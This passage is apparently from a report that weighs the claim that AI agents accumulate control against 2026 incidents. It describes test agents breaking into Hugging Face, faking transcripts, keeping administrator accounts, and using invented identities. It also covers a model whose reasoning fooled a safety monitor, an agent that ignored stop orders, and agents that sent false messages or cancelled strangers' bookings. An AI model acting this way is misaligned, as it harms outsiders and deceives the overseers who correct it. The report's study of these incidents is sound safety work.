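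The sandbox rate records whether a model used an outside credential, so a model that used one once and kept no copy scores the same as a model that saved a copy for later. Hinton's fourth premise depends on that difference. A tester could measure it by leaving each model in the same sandbox after it had escaped and giving it a second task with an easy, permitted solution. A model that had used the credential only to get past the obstacle would have no reason to use it again. If it did use the credential again, or had stored a copy, that would be the first direct sign that overreach leads to lasting control.

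## Incidents in which agents under test reached real systems

In two incidents in the summer of 2026, agents used access that earlier agents had left behind. Both incidents began as cybersecurity tests, and in both the agents attacked real organisations or people outside the test. Several other incidents disclosed that year followed the same pattern.

These tests are a poor guide to what a travel assistant would do, for two reasons. The testers had told the agents to break into a computer, and the agents overreached by breaking into the wrong one. The testers had also switched off the filters that normally block such work, because they wanted to measure everything the models could do.

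### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 95% of the agents that later caused trouble ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. None of them had permission to use the internet or to contact each other.

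Many of the tasks, roughly 30–40% by the benchmark developers' estimate, are impossible because the flaws they involve are useless to an attacker. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed once they had found a way to talk to each other.

The fullest account of what the agents talked about is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Most of the transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They couldn't rule out that it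 had misled them.

On 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible noticed that it could leave short messages for other agents in a service meant for installing software, and it asked them for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there, and by 13 July about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They handed out assignments, set up mailboxes and vetoed each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

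Within hours, the agents also worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without using the flaw. Submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they took it to mean that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the grader they expected.

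About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn more about this grader. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the company's production machines, gained the equivalent of administrator rights over one cluster of computers, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's private network and its internal messaging system.

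OpenAI first gave a simpler explanation in its July announcement, which said the models had correctly worked out that Hugging Face held the benchmark's solutions (Fortune, 2026). METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 89 were interested in solutions or in other agents' transcripts, but 97 were interested in the grader. Many already believed that their task had no solution to steal. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and the two motives are hard to tell apart.

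The agents kept much of the access they gained. In late June, before the Hugging Face attack, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run became administrators of the installation service. One of them created a permanent account there, and others added software that let them keep control until OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July. Agents regained administrator rights on 13 July. Six days later, in a separate test, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that the earlier activity had left in storage and used it to become administrators again. When OpenAI cleaned up, it removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

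No agent told a human about any of this. METR's scan found only three to six agents that considered it, and they dropped the idea because it wasn't their task or because they saw nobody to tell. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead. At least 96 transcripts contain faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while a different one ran. The examples METR found were small trials. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to tamper with transcripts, they aimed to fool the automated grader rather than people, but a falsified transcript also misleads any person who reads it. The agents were also dishonest with Hugging Face. One labelled a malicious change to the company's private code as temporary network diagnostics.

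A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. Another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset and asked the other agents on the message board for consent. It dropped the idea when one of them objected that this would be manipulating a real person. The agent that objected had itself found the stolen credentials that began the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

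Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several chances OpenAI had to stop the agents earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the installation service as a message board. The on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. Hugging Face announced a break-in to its systems on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI connected its own agents to it.

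### False identities in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. The agents had to find their way through a simulated network, and unlike OpenAI's agents, they had internet access so they could download tools. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

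In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent had mistaken two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in names and web addresses.

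The agent gained very little from all this. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. The agent did obtain accounts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It left public messages there offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found the messages and reused both.

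The agent didn't report its actions to AISI, which learned of them when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Editing the posts is the clearest attempt in any of these incidents to deceive people about what an agent had done. But the people the agent deceived were outsiders who stood between it and its task, and the agents didn't try to attack AISI's own systems or break out of the test machine.

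### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. It found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth turned up in August. The agents were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which they break into a fictional company's computers to retrieve a flag. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises.

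| Model | What it reached | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Several outside systems | Tried to abort the task, couldn't, and then broke in |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Credentials and several hundred rows of data from a company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
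| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 computers that ran its malicious software, and a security firm's database | Argued that it was still in a simulation and carried on |
| Unreleased research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually concluded that the company was real and stopped |

Of the reported incidents, the Mythos 5 case is the closest to Hinton's airport example. The agent was trying to publish a malicious software package under a name that the fictional company's computers would install. Publishing on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, required an account, the account required an email address, the email provider required a phone number, and a phone number cost money. So the agent tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. It failed to raise any money, then found a free email provider that didn't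 require a phone number and stopped looking for funds.

Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026. The package was online for about an hour. One of the 15 computers that ran it belonged to a security firm that checks new software for malware, and the agent used the firm's credentials to get into the firm's database.

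Anthropic later changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July, it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had reasonably believed their instructions. By September, Anthropic had tested that belief by resuming the Mythos 5 transcript from particular points with clearer evidence that the environment was real. The model became more willing to admit that real people might be harmed, but it mostly continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the task history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

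Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also withdrew some of the credit it had given its research model for stopping, because the model kept attacking in most reruns from earlier points in the transcript.

Anthropic's findings about what the agents told their overseers are more reassuring than OpenAI's. The models worked alone, pursued nothing beyond the exercise and didn't try to hide what they had done. But nobody at Anthropic knew until the company searched the transcripts, and the victims it managed to contact hadn't noticed either. Even an honest record of a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. A monitoring system that Anthropic tried, which reads this reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's argument that everything was simulated convinced the monitor too. When Anthropic questioned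 Mythos 5 afterwards, the model admitted possible harm more readily if it was told that no outsider would see the answer.

Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

### How much the tests explain

Hinton took the summer's incidents as a warning about smarter systems. OpenAI attributes its own incident to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as its developers intended. Others put more of the blame on badly built tests. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new products.

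The way these incidents became public makes it unlikely that they were publicity stunts. Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell. OpenAI's technical report also includes unflattering details, such as the decision in June to let the test continue. Commercial interest probably has more effect on how companies describe an incident than on whether it happened. Anthropic ended its July post with a list of ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, all of them flattering to Anthropic, and retracted the most important one in its September assessment.

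The complaint about the tests is much stronger. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and let them work on some of these for days. Anthropic's agents had false information about where they were. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task, and AISI hadn't told any of the agents what they mustn't do online. OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that moving a model from the research setting to the software and standing instructions that customers get could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

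But a faulty test can't explain why models behaved so differently in the same test. In AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs, though some may have been less capable. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of attempts, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. AISI also saw unauthorised actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

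Confusion about the rules does not explain what OpenAI's agents did either. METR found no agent that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and many others recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway. Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrongly thought it had permission, and it went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues to the transcript that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident.

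This behaviour may not depend on hacking tasks either. OpenAI recorded similar behaviour in May, during training on ordinary work. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet that linked to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it tried to get some by breaking into the installation service, but failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a protein database left a note asking whether anybody had the file. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, on a site that offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the computer and used it to change the time.

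Nobody had told these agents to attack anything. Their tasks were clerical, with a missing file or button, and were similar to filling in an airline form that asks for a passport number. The tasks ran inside a training system, and OpenAI hadn't meant to make them impossible.

### A high score or more control

Training rewarded the agent that changed the time on the post. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model and found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. That finding and the agents' preoccupation with a grader both support the reward-hacking explanation. Anthropic found less support for it in its own case. Biased reasoning like Mythos 5's did appear in training, but it didn't become more frequent, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause.

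Reward hacking and Hinton's argument are compatible, though people often present them as competing explanations. Hinton argues that control is a means to an end, and for OpenAI's agents the end was a high score. These incidents confirm his narrower claim, that capable agents will sometimes take control nobody gave them, and they happened outside a laboratory's simulated company. His broader claim is that control is such a useful subgoal that agents will pursue it in general and keep it.

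The evidence for the first half of that broader claim is mixed. Mythos 5 looked for money because it needed a phone number, and stopped looking when it no longer needed the number. OpenAI's agents were less focused. METR tagged 66 of the 100 agents it examined as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 44 as exploring opportunistically. Agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help. The first agent to run commands on the company's machines reasoned that the logs there might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left to help the others. Some agents wrote that general capabilities could be useful to the group. This behavior is closer to "get more control" than anything in the controlled experiments, although almost all of the same agents also sought information about the grader.

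Hinton expects survival to be another subgoal, but this is harder to reconcile with how the agents behaved. On the message board, agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash them, so that the rest could learn from the result. Others recruited volunteers and pressured the reluctant. One agent considering such a request wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

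That an agent gave up its own run for agents it didn't know counts against any instinct for self-preservation, which Hinton also disclaims. The behaviour partly fits his logic, since survival is worth nothing to an agent whose task is already lost. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help the others, and METR saw hardly any cases of agents trading favours. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, and believes this habit carried over to situations where nobody had asked for collaboration. A habit of teamwork predicts this behaviour better than a wish for control or a high score, neither of which predicts it at all.

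Little is known about what the agents would have done with their access after succeeding, because an agent in these tests stops running when it submits its answer. There are a few hints. The agent that had organised much of the work on the message board hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to its own target. It seemed to lose interest when they weren't, though its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials on 13 July, one of the remaining agents considered making a new one, found that it couldn't, and decided to wait. Another posted on the board that this line of work was dead. But other agents were breaking back into OpenAI's installation service the same day, and it isn't clear what they did with the administrator rights they got.

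An individual agent could accumulate very little because it disappeared at the end of its run. Access built up in the places where agents left things for each other. An agent that reached OpenAI's message board on 11 July found working credentials, tools and instructions that other agents had taken days to assemble, and many newcomers joined the attack almost immediately. AISI's agents inherited accounts in the same way, on a much smaller scale. The inventory S grew from task to task even though no single agent held it throughout. This is the best evidence so far for Hinton's fourth premise, that control builds up beyond the task. It doesn't show that any agent set out to build a lasting position. The agents that became administrators again on 19 July may have done so because the access was available and useful, just as an assistant might use a forgotten payment card.

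OpenAI had already emptied the store once. On 6 July, it replaced the installation service with a fresh copy, which erased every message the agents had left, and withdrew the shared login they had been using. Two days later, new agents found another way to leave each other messages. They had no access to the old board, but OpenAI thinks the research model probably got the idea from earlier message boards that were in use during part of its training.

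## Agents in everyday use and the access people give them

Months before it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, METR had begun collecting smaller cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. By May 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 of them:

| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| METR's own evaluations | 18 |
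| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR picked the first 18 cases from more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations that it judged to be cheating, choosing those that looked most interesting on a quick review. The next 24 came from an AI agent's search of public documents, from which METR kept every case that a company had described in enough detail. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

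METR believes most of the 24 public cases happened during real use. But 21 of them come from system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes about its new models, and 13 of those concern Claude Mythos Preview. Many of the users were therefore probably Anthropic staff. The collection can't show that Claude misbehaves more than other models, because it depends heavily on which companies write up their failures.

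METR grades each incident for overreach and for deception. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on a closer look. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the logs. METR doesn't report how many incidents involved gaining access. That number can't be worked out from the overreach grades, because METR's *Progress Report* (2026) counts breaking out of a sandbox, getting around a safeguard and using resources the agent wasn't meant to have all as overreach, so an agent that skipped a check is counted along with one that took a password.

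In the same report, which covers March to June 2026, METR concludes that agents routinely overreached or deceived people on hard tasks, to finish them or appear to. But METR knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious steps "to gain long-term power". This is the most direct statement anyone has made about whether agents accumulate control in ordinary work, and it counts against Hinton's fourth premise. METR wrote it before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had created administrator accounts for themselves, though those agents were in a test.

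METR also judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down, but METR expected that to change within months.

### A deleted inbox and a gym waiting list

Two of the best-known cases from private use involve OpenClaw, a program for running an AI agent on one's own computer. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Willison (2026) quotes her instruction, which included "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the program compacted the agent's history into a summary that left out the instruction, and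 the agent started deleting emails.

Yue noticed and sent three orders to stop from her phone within about two minutes. The agent continued, and a comment in its commands mentioned looping until everything old was gone. She had to run to the computer and kill the processes by hand. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later admitted violating her instruction and promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise offers little protection if the next compaction can delete it too.

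This is the failure Chen measured. It explains why the deletions began, but not why the orders to stop had no effect. Carelessness doesn't explain that either. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a reply in which Yue said she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files.

The agent overreached badly, but it gained no control. Yue had given it access to the inbox herself, and it used that access only to destroy things. Programmers have reported similar losses. The AI Incident Database describes a software engineer, Bruno Lemos, who asked GPT-5.6 Sol for sample data to use in local tests. The project's test settings pointed to his live database, so when the agent ran the existing tests and cleaned up after them, it emptied a table of users there. That is closer to an accident than to overreach.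 OpenAI acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards.

The second OpenClaw case is more useful for Hinton's argument, because the agent acted to get its user what he wanted. An Australian called Andrew had asked his agent to book gym classes. Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), citing an ABC News report, recounts that the agent discovered it could book classes several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent tested this by cancelling the first person's place, then told Andrew he had moved up to third. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) explains that the booking system did not stop customers from cancelling each other's reservations.

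Andrew asked the agent to put the person back, but it couldn't. He had only asked a question, and the agent had treated it as an order, or at least as permission to experiment with a stranger's booking. Even if we interpret his implied authority generously, it didn't cover other customers' bookings.

It is less clear whether the agent accumulated anything. Andrew got the better place on the list, and the agent learned of a flaw in the gym's software. It could exploit the flaw the next time he was on a waiting list, if it remembered the flaw and the gym hadn't fixed it. There is no report that the agent used the flaw again, and it told Andrew straight away what it had done.

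The details come from Andrew and his messages. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* notes that he works for a company that sells AI products. The Australian government's cyber security advice about the case (ASD, 2026) cites the ABC report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Two academics who spoke to Anadolu about the case disagreed more about how alarming it was than about what had happened. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, accepted that the agent had pursued its goal in a way its user hadn't intended, but warned against calling every such incident "rogue AI". Bruce Schneier thought it a perfect example of a genie, which grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want, and imagined an agent that hacks an airline's database because the flight is full. Neither described an agent with a goal beyond the booking.

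### An "always" that covered more than its user thought

An agent can also gain control because someone gives it. In September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's new personal agent, Muse, sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address* reproduces the exchange from his screenshots. The keyboard was listed at $15. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed to a sale, gave the buyer his home address and arranged a pickup that evening. The buyer arrived at about 9:15, waited, and left angry at 9:38. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that a message saying "Yep, I'm here!" had meanwhile gone out from Robb's account, also without his knowledge.

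Robb complained that he had never approved the deal. According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, he then went through the records with Meta and found that Muse had asked during setup whether it could message interested buyers once or always, and that he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that included the pickup address he had typed in. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer. Meta said it had found no breach of its privacy rules and, by Robb's account, promised to explain the permission more clearly.

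Muse stayed within the permission as Meta had built it but went beyond what Robb thought he was granting, so whether this was overreach depends on whose understanding of the permission counts. The false message is hard to defend on either view, since permission to send messages doesn't cover sending false ones. Muse also made a clear mistake with another item when it suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set.

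One tap during setup let Muse speak for Robb to any buyer for as long as he left the setting alone. Muse took no access itself, so a log of violations would not include the tap, even though everything that went wrong with the keyboard followed from it.

Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, reported that Meta's Muse had watched the notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without his permission. Meta's spokesperson replied that Muse can do this only if the user switches on two separate settings. Aten says he didn't grant those permissions. Apple announced new controls in early October and complained that agents were getting broad access without users' "full knowledge and understanding".

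### What Muse and Dots invite people to connect

Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) describes the permissions users can give Muse. Users can connect email, calendars and shopping apps, and can let Muse read email without sending any. Muse needs approval for every purchase. For other tasks, users choose whether it must ask and how long the permission lasts. Meta connects Facebook, Instagram and Threads automatically if the user's accounts are already linked. Meta also says that Muse ignores login codes and password-reset links in a connected inbox. If that works, it removes the main reason why access to one inbox can give an agent more control than ten passwords would.

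OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, have broader access. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reported at their launch in September that Dots can work with more than 4,000 apps, use saved passwords without showing them to the model, and control the user's computer if the user connects it. When a dot looks in the background for useful things to do, OpenAI restricts it to reading. Otherwise, it follows built-in rules about when to ask the user, who can change those rules.

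Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that by December OpenAI had made Dots available on cheaper subscriptions and let the agents sign in to websites through a password manager. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, Dots became available by default on 18 November in companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise, unless an administrator opted out, so an employee can have one without anyone at the company having decided that she should.

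Most of these designs are sensible, but two features still favour the accumulation of control. The first is that an agent does its job better the more it has access to. *OpenAI's Dots explained*, in The Indian Express, makes this point about personal agents generally. A user who disconnects her calendar gets worse help the same day but can't see the benefit of disconnecting it.

Some of the work people give agents has no end. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises agents that take on "ongoing responsibilities", such as watching for a rise in the internet bill. Such an agent needs its access for as long as it keeps watching, whereas access kept after a one-time task, such as arranging a trip, would count as retained.

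### How approval changes with experience

The best figures on how people's caution changes come from programmers. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

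Anthropic called this a "steady accumulation of trust". It also cautioned, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings, so part of the rise may just be people setting up the product the way they like it. Nervous users may also have been more likely to give up before reaching 750 sessions, which would raise the average even if nobody changed their habits.

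Experienced users also interrupt the agent more. The summary on jc-aiwiki puts the interruption rate at 5% for people with about ten sessions and around 9% for experienced users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* suggests that they step in when something looks unusual. Instead of checking each step beforehand, these users seem to watch the work and stop it when necessary. That can be good supervision for a programmer's assistant, whose mistakes appear on the screen. It is much less useful for an agent that answers buyers while its owner is out, and Yue's experience shows that an interruption doesn't always reach the agent.

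Another, more often quoted figure from Anthropic is that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. This rate doesn't prove that people approve requests without reading them. If 7% of requests deserve a refusal, a user who refuses exactly those requests and a user who refuses 7% at random both approve 93%. Telling these users apart would require planting requests that should be refused and counting how many get through. Yan's experiment came close to this, and most of the overreach got through.

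Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe, because people tire of it. He prefers having a second AI system review each action, though he points out that Anthropic's version would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. Cursor, which sells a coding tool with such a reviewer, says that only about 7% of chats with the reviewer on interrupt the user. Users avoid the fatigue because they have delegated the approvals as well as the work. Meta likewise has a separate agent check what Muse does against the user's permissions.

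### Losing influence when no system seeks it

If people keep giving agents access because it is useful, and then let agents do the supervising too, they could lose control even if no agent ever takes it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen to humanity as a whole. A shorter version appeared that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

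Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument with two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second, which the researchers consider easier to overlook, is that these systems can't run without people. Companies need workers, whose wages pay for most of what companies sell. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Even a dictator has to keep some people content.

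AI that does the work better and more cheaply would weaken the second kind of influence. It would also weaken the first, because a strike achieves nothing when the employer doesn't need the strikers. This could happen even if every system carried out its instructions correctly. A company that requires human approval for every decision would lose business to one that doesn't, and governments that fear falling behind others face the same pressure. Kulveit and colleagues compare the outcome to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to pay less attention to citizens whose taxes they don't need.

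They argue that using one institution to correct another, for instance by having the state tax AI companies and share out the money, only moves the problem from one institution to the other. People who live on state payments depend on the state's goodwill and no longer have the leverage they had as taxpayers.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario leaves out how societies behave, because every feedback loop in it makes things worse and people slide towards disaster without resisting. He expects resistance, political conflict and reversals, as with earlier technologies, so he considers a smooth decline improbable. In the Muse case, Robb disconnected the agent from most of his apps and Apple tightened its controls, which are small signs of such resistance.

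Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. That is plausible for a single company in a competitive market, but much less so for a law that binds all competitors at once. Their scenario depends on such laws failing, or on nobody passing them in time. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed either, and a violent conflict over AI might be worse than the decline it prevented.

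Another objection concerns ownership. In an interview with co-author David Duvenaud, Rob Wiblin asked why people should feel disempowered if they own the AI systems and collect the profits. Duvenaud agreed that such protections would be worth having. The paper allows for a future in which people are rich but have little say over what the economy does. People can receive income from assets they don't control, as members of a pension fund do. But an owner who understands what her agents are doing and can replace them still has control in the sense relevant here, however much work they do. The argument therefore holds only if owners no longer understand their agents or would lose too much by overruling them.

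Evidence for any of this is thin so far. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They searched for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways they wouldn't endorse. Severe potential for each appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of the worst, people asked what to write to a partner, sent the text word for word and came straight back for the next message. A few later regretted it and said the messages weren't really them.

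In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe cases became more common, though the researchers can't say why, and the mix of users may have changed. Users also rated these conversations higher than average. That fits the argument, because it means that neither the customer nor the company has an immediate reason to object. The study covers chats, not agents with passwords. Two of its four researchers, including Duvenaud, also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Deferring to somebody isn't in itself a loss of power, as the researchers note, and neither is forgetting how to navigate by the stars once you have GPS.

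### Access taken and access given

Individual cases of agents taking access are far better documented than the growth of access that users grant, with transcripts, log files and in some cases admissions by the company responsible. Outside developers' tests, however, none of these cases clearly shows an agent taking access from its user and then keeping it for later work. Few reports describe the growth of granted access as an incident, but according to the companies' help pages a permission lasts until the user removes it, and the Claude Code figures show permissions widening with use. For accumulation specifically, the evidence that people hand over control is stronger than the evidence that agents seize it.

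Access that a person gives an agent is also easier to take back than access the agent took, at least for one person. Muse lists its connections and the user can disconnect them, but a person has to discover access that an agent took before removing it. Neither kind of access can be fully reversed. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card reads the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. OpenAI lets users stop Dots and ChatGPT from sharing memory, but that doesn't automatically delete what the agent has already received.

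When a company has reorganised itself around its agents, changing their permissions is the easiest part of taking back the work. The staff who used to do it may have left, and nobody may remember how it was done. A permission can therefore stay formally revocable long after revoking it has become too expensive. This part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on speculation about humanity.

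Requests for permission connect the two routes. If the user agrees, the agent may keep the new permission. If she refuses, the agent faces an obstacle, and agents in *Instrumental Choices* were most likely to take a forbidden shortcut when they faced one.

If an agent asks for one new standing permission a month and its user approves 93% of the requests, it will gain about 11 permissions in a year, assuming she revokes none. Programmers approve Claude Code's requests at that rate, though those requests are much smaller. The agent's developer could truthfully report that its agents never exceeded their authority that year. Only an inventory of permissions would reveal the growth, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could presumably compile one for their own products.

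### What nobody counts

METR's 44 incidents can't be converted into a rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks agents carried out over the same period. Even with that number, the estimated rate would depend on what share of incidents people notice and report. Suppose 20 incidents become public out of 100 million tasks. If one incident in ten becomes public, there were 200 incidents, or one in every 500,000 tasks. If only one in ten thousand becomes public, there were 200,000 incidents, or one in every 500 tasks.

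Trends are just as hard to interpret. AInauten's *Immer mehr Vorfälle, in denen AI der Kontrolle entgleitet* reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects complaints about AI from posts on X, found more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the June figure. The Hugging Face attack also happened in July, giving people a new reason to post about strange actions by their agents. The number of people using agents probably grew as well.

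Companies choose what to disclose, and METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that they didn't report or didn't catch. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with the right to run the models involved and examine their training data. That would improve the record of large failures inside AI companies but do little for a reviewer in Toronto or a gym in Australia.

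The cases that became public are also the ones that went visibly wrong. Yue saw her email disappear, and Robb had an angry stranger at his door. Andrew found out what his agent had done only because it told him. If it had reported only that he was now third on the list, he would probably have been pleased, and the person who lost the place might have blamed the gym.
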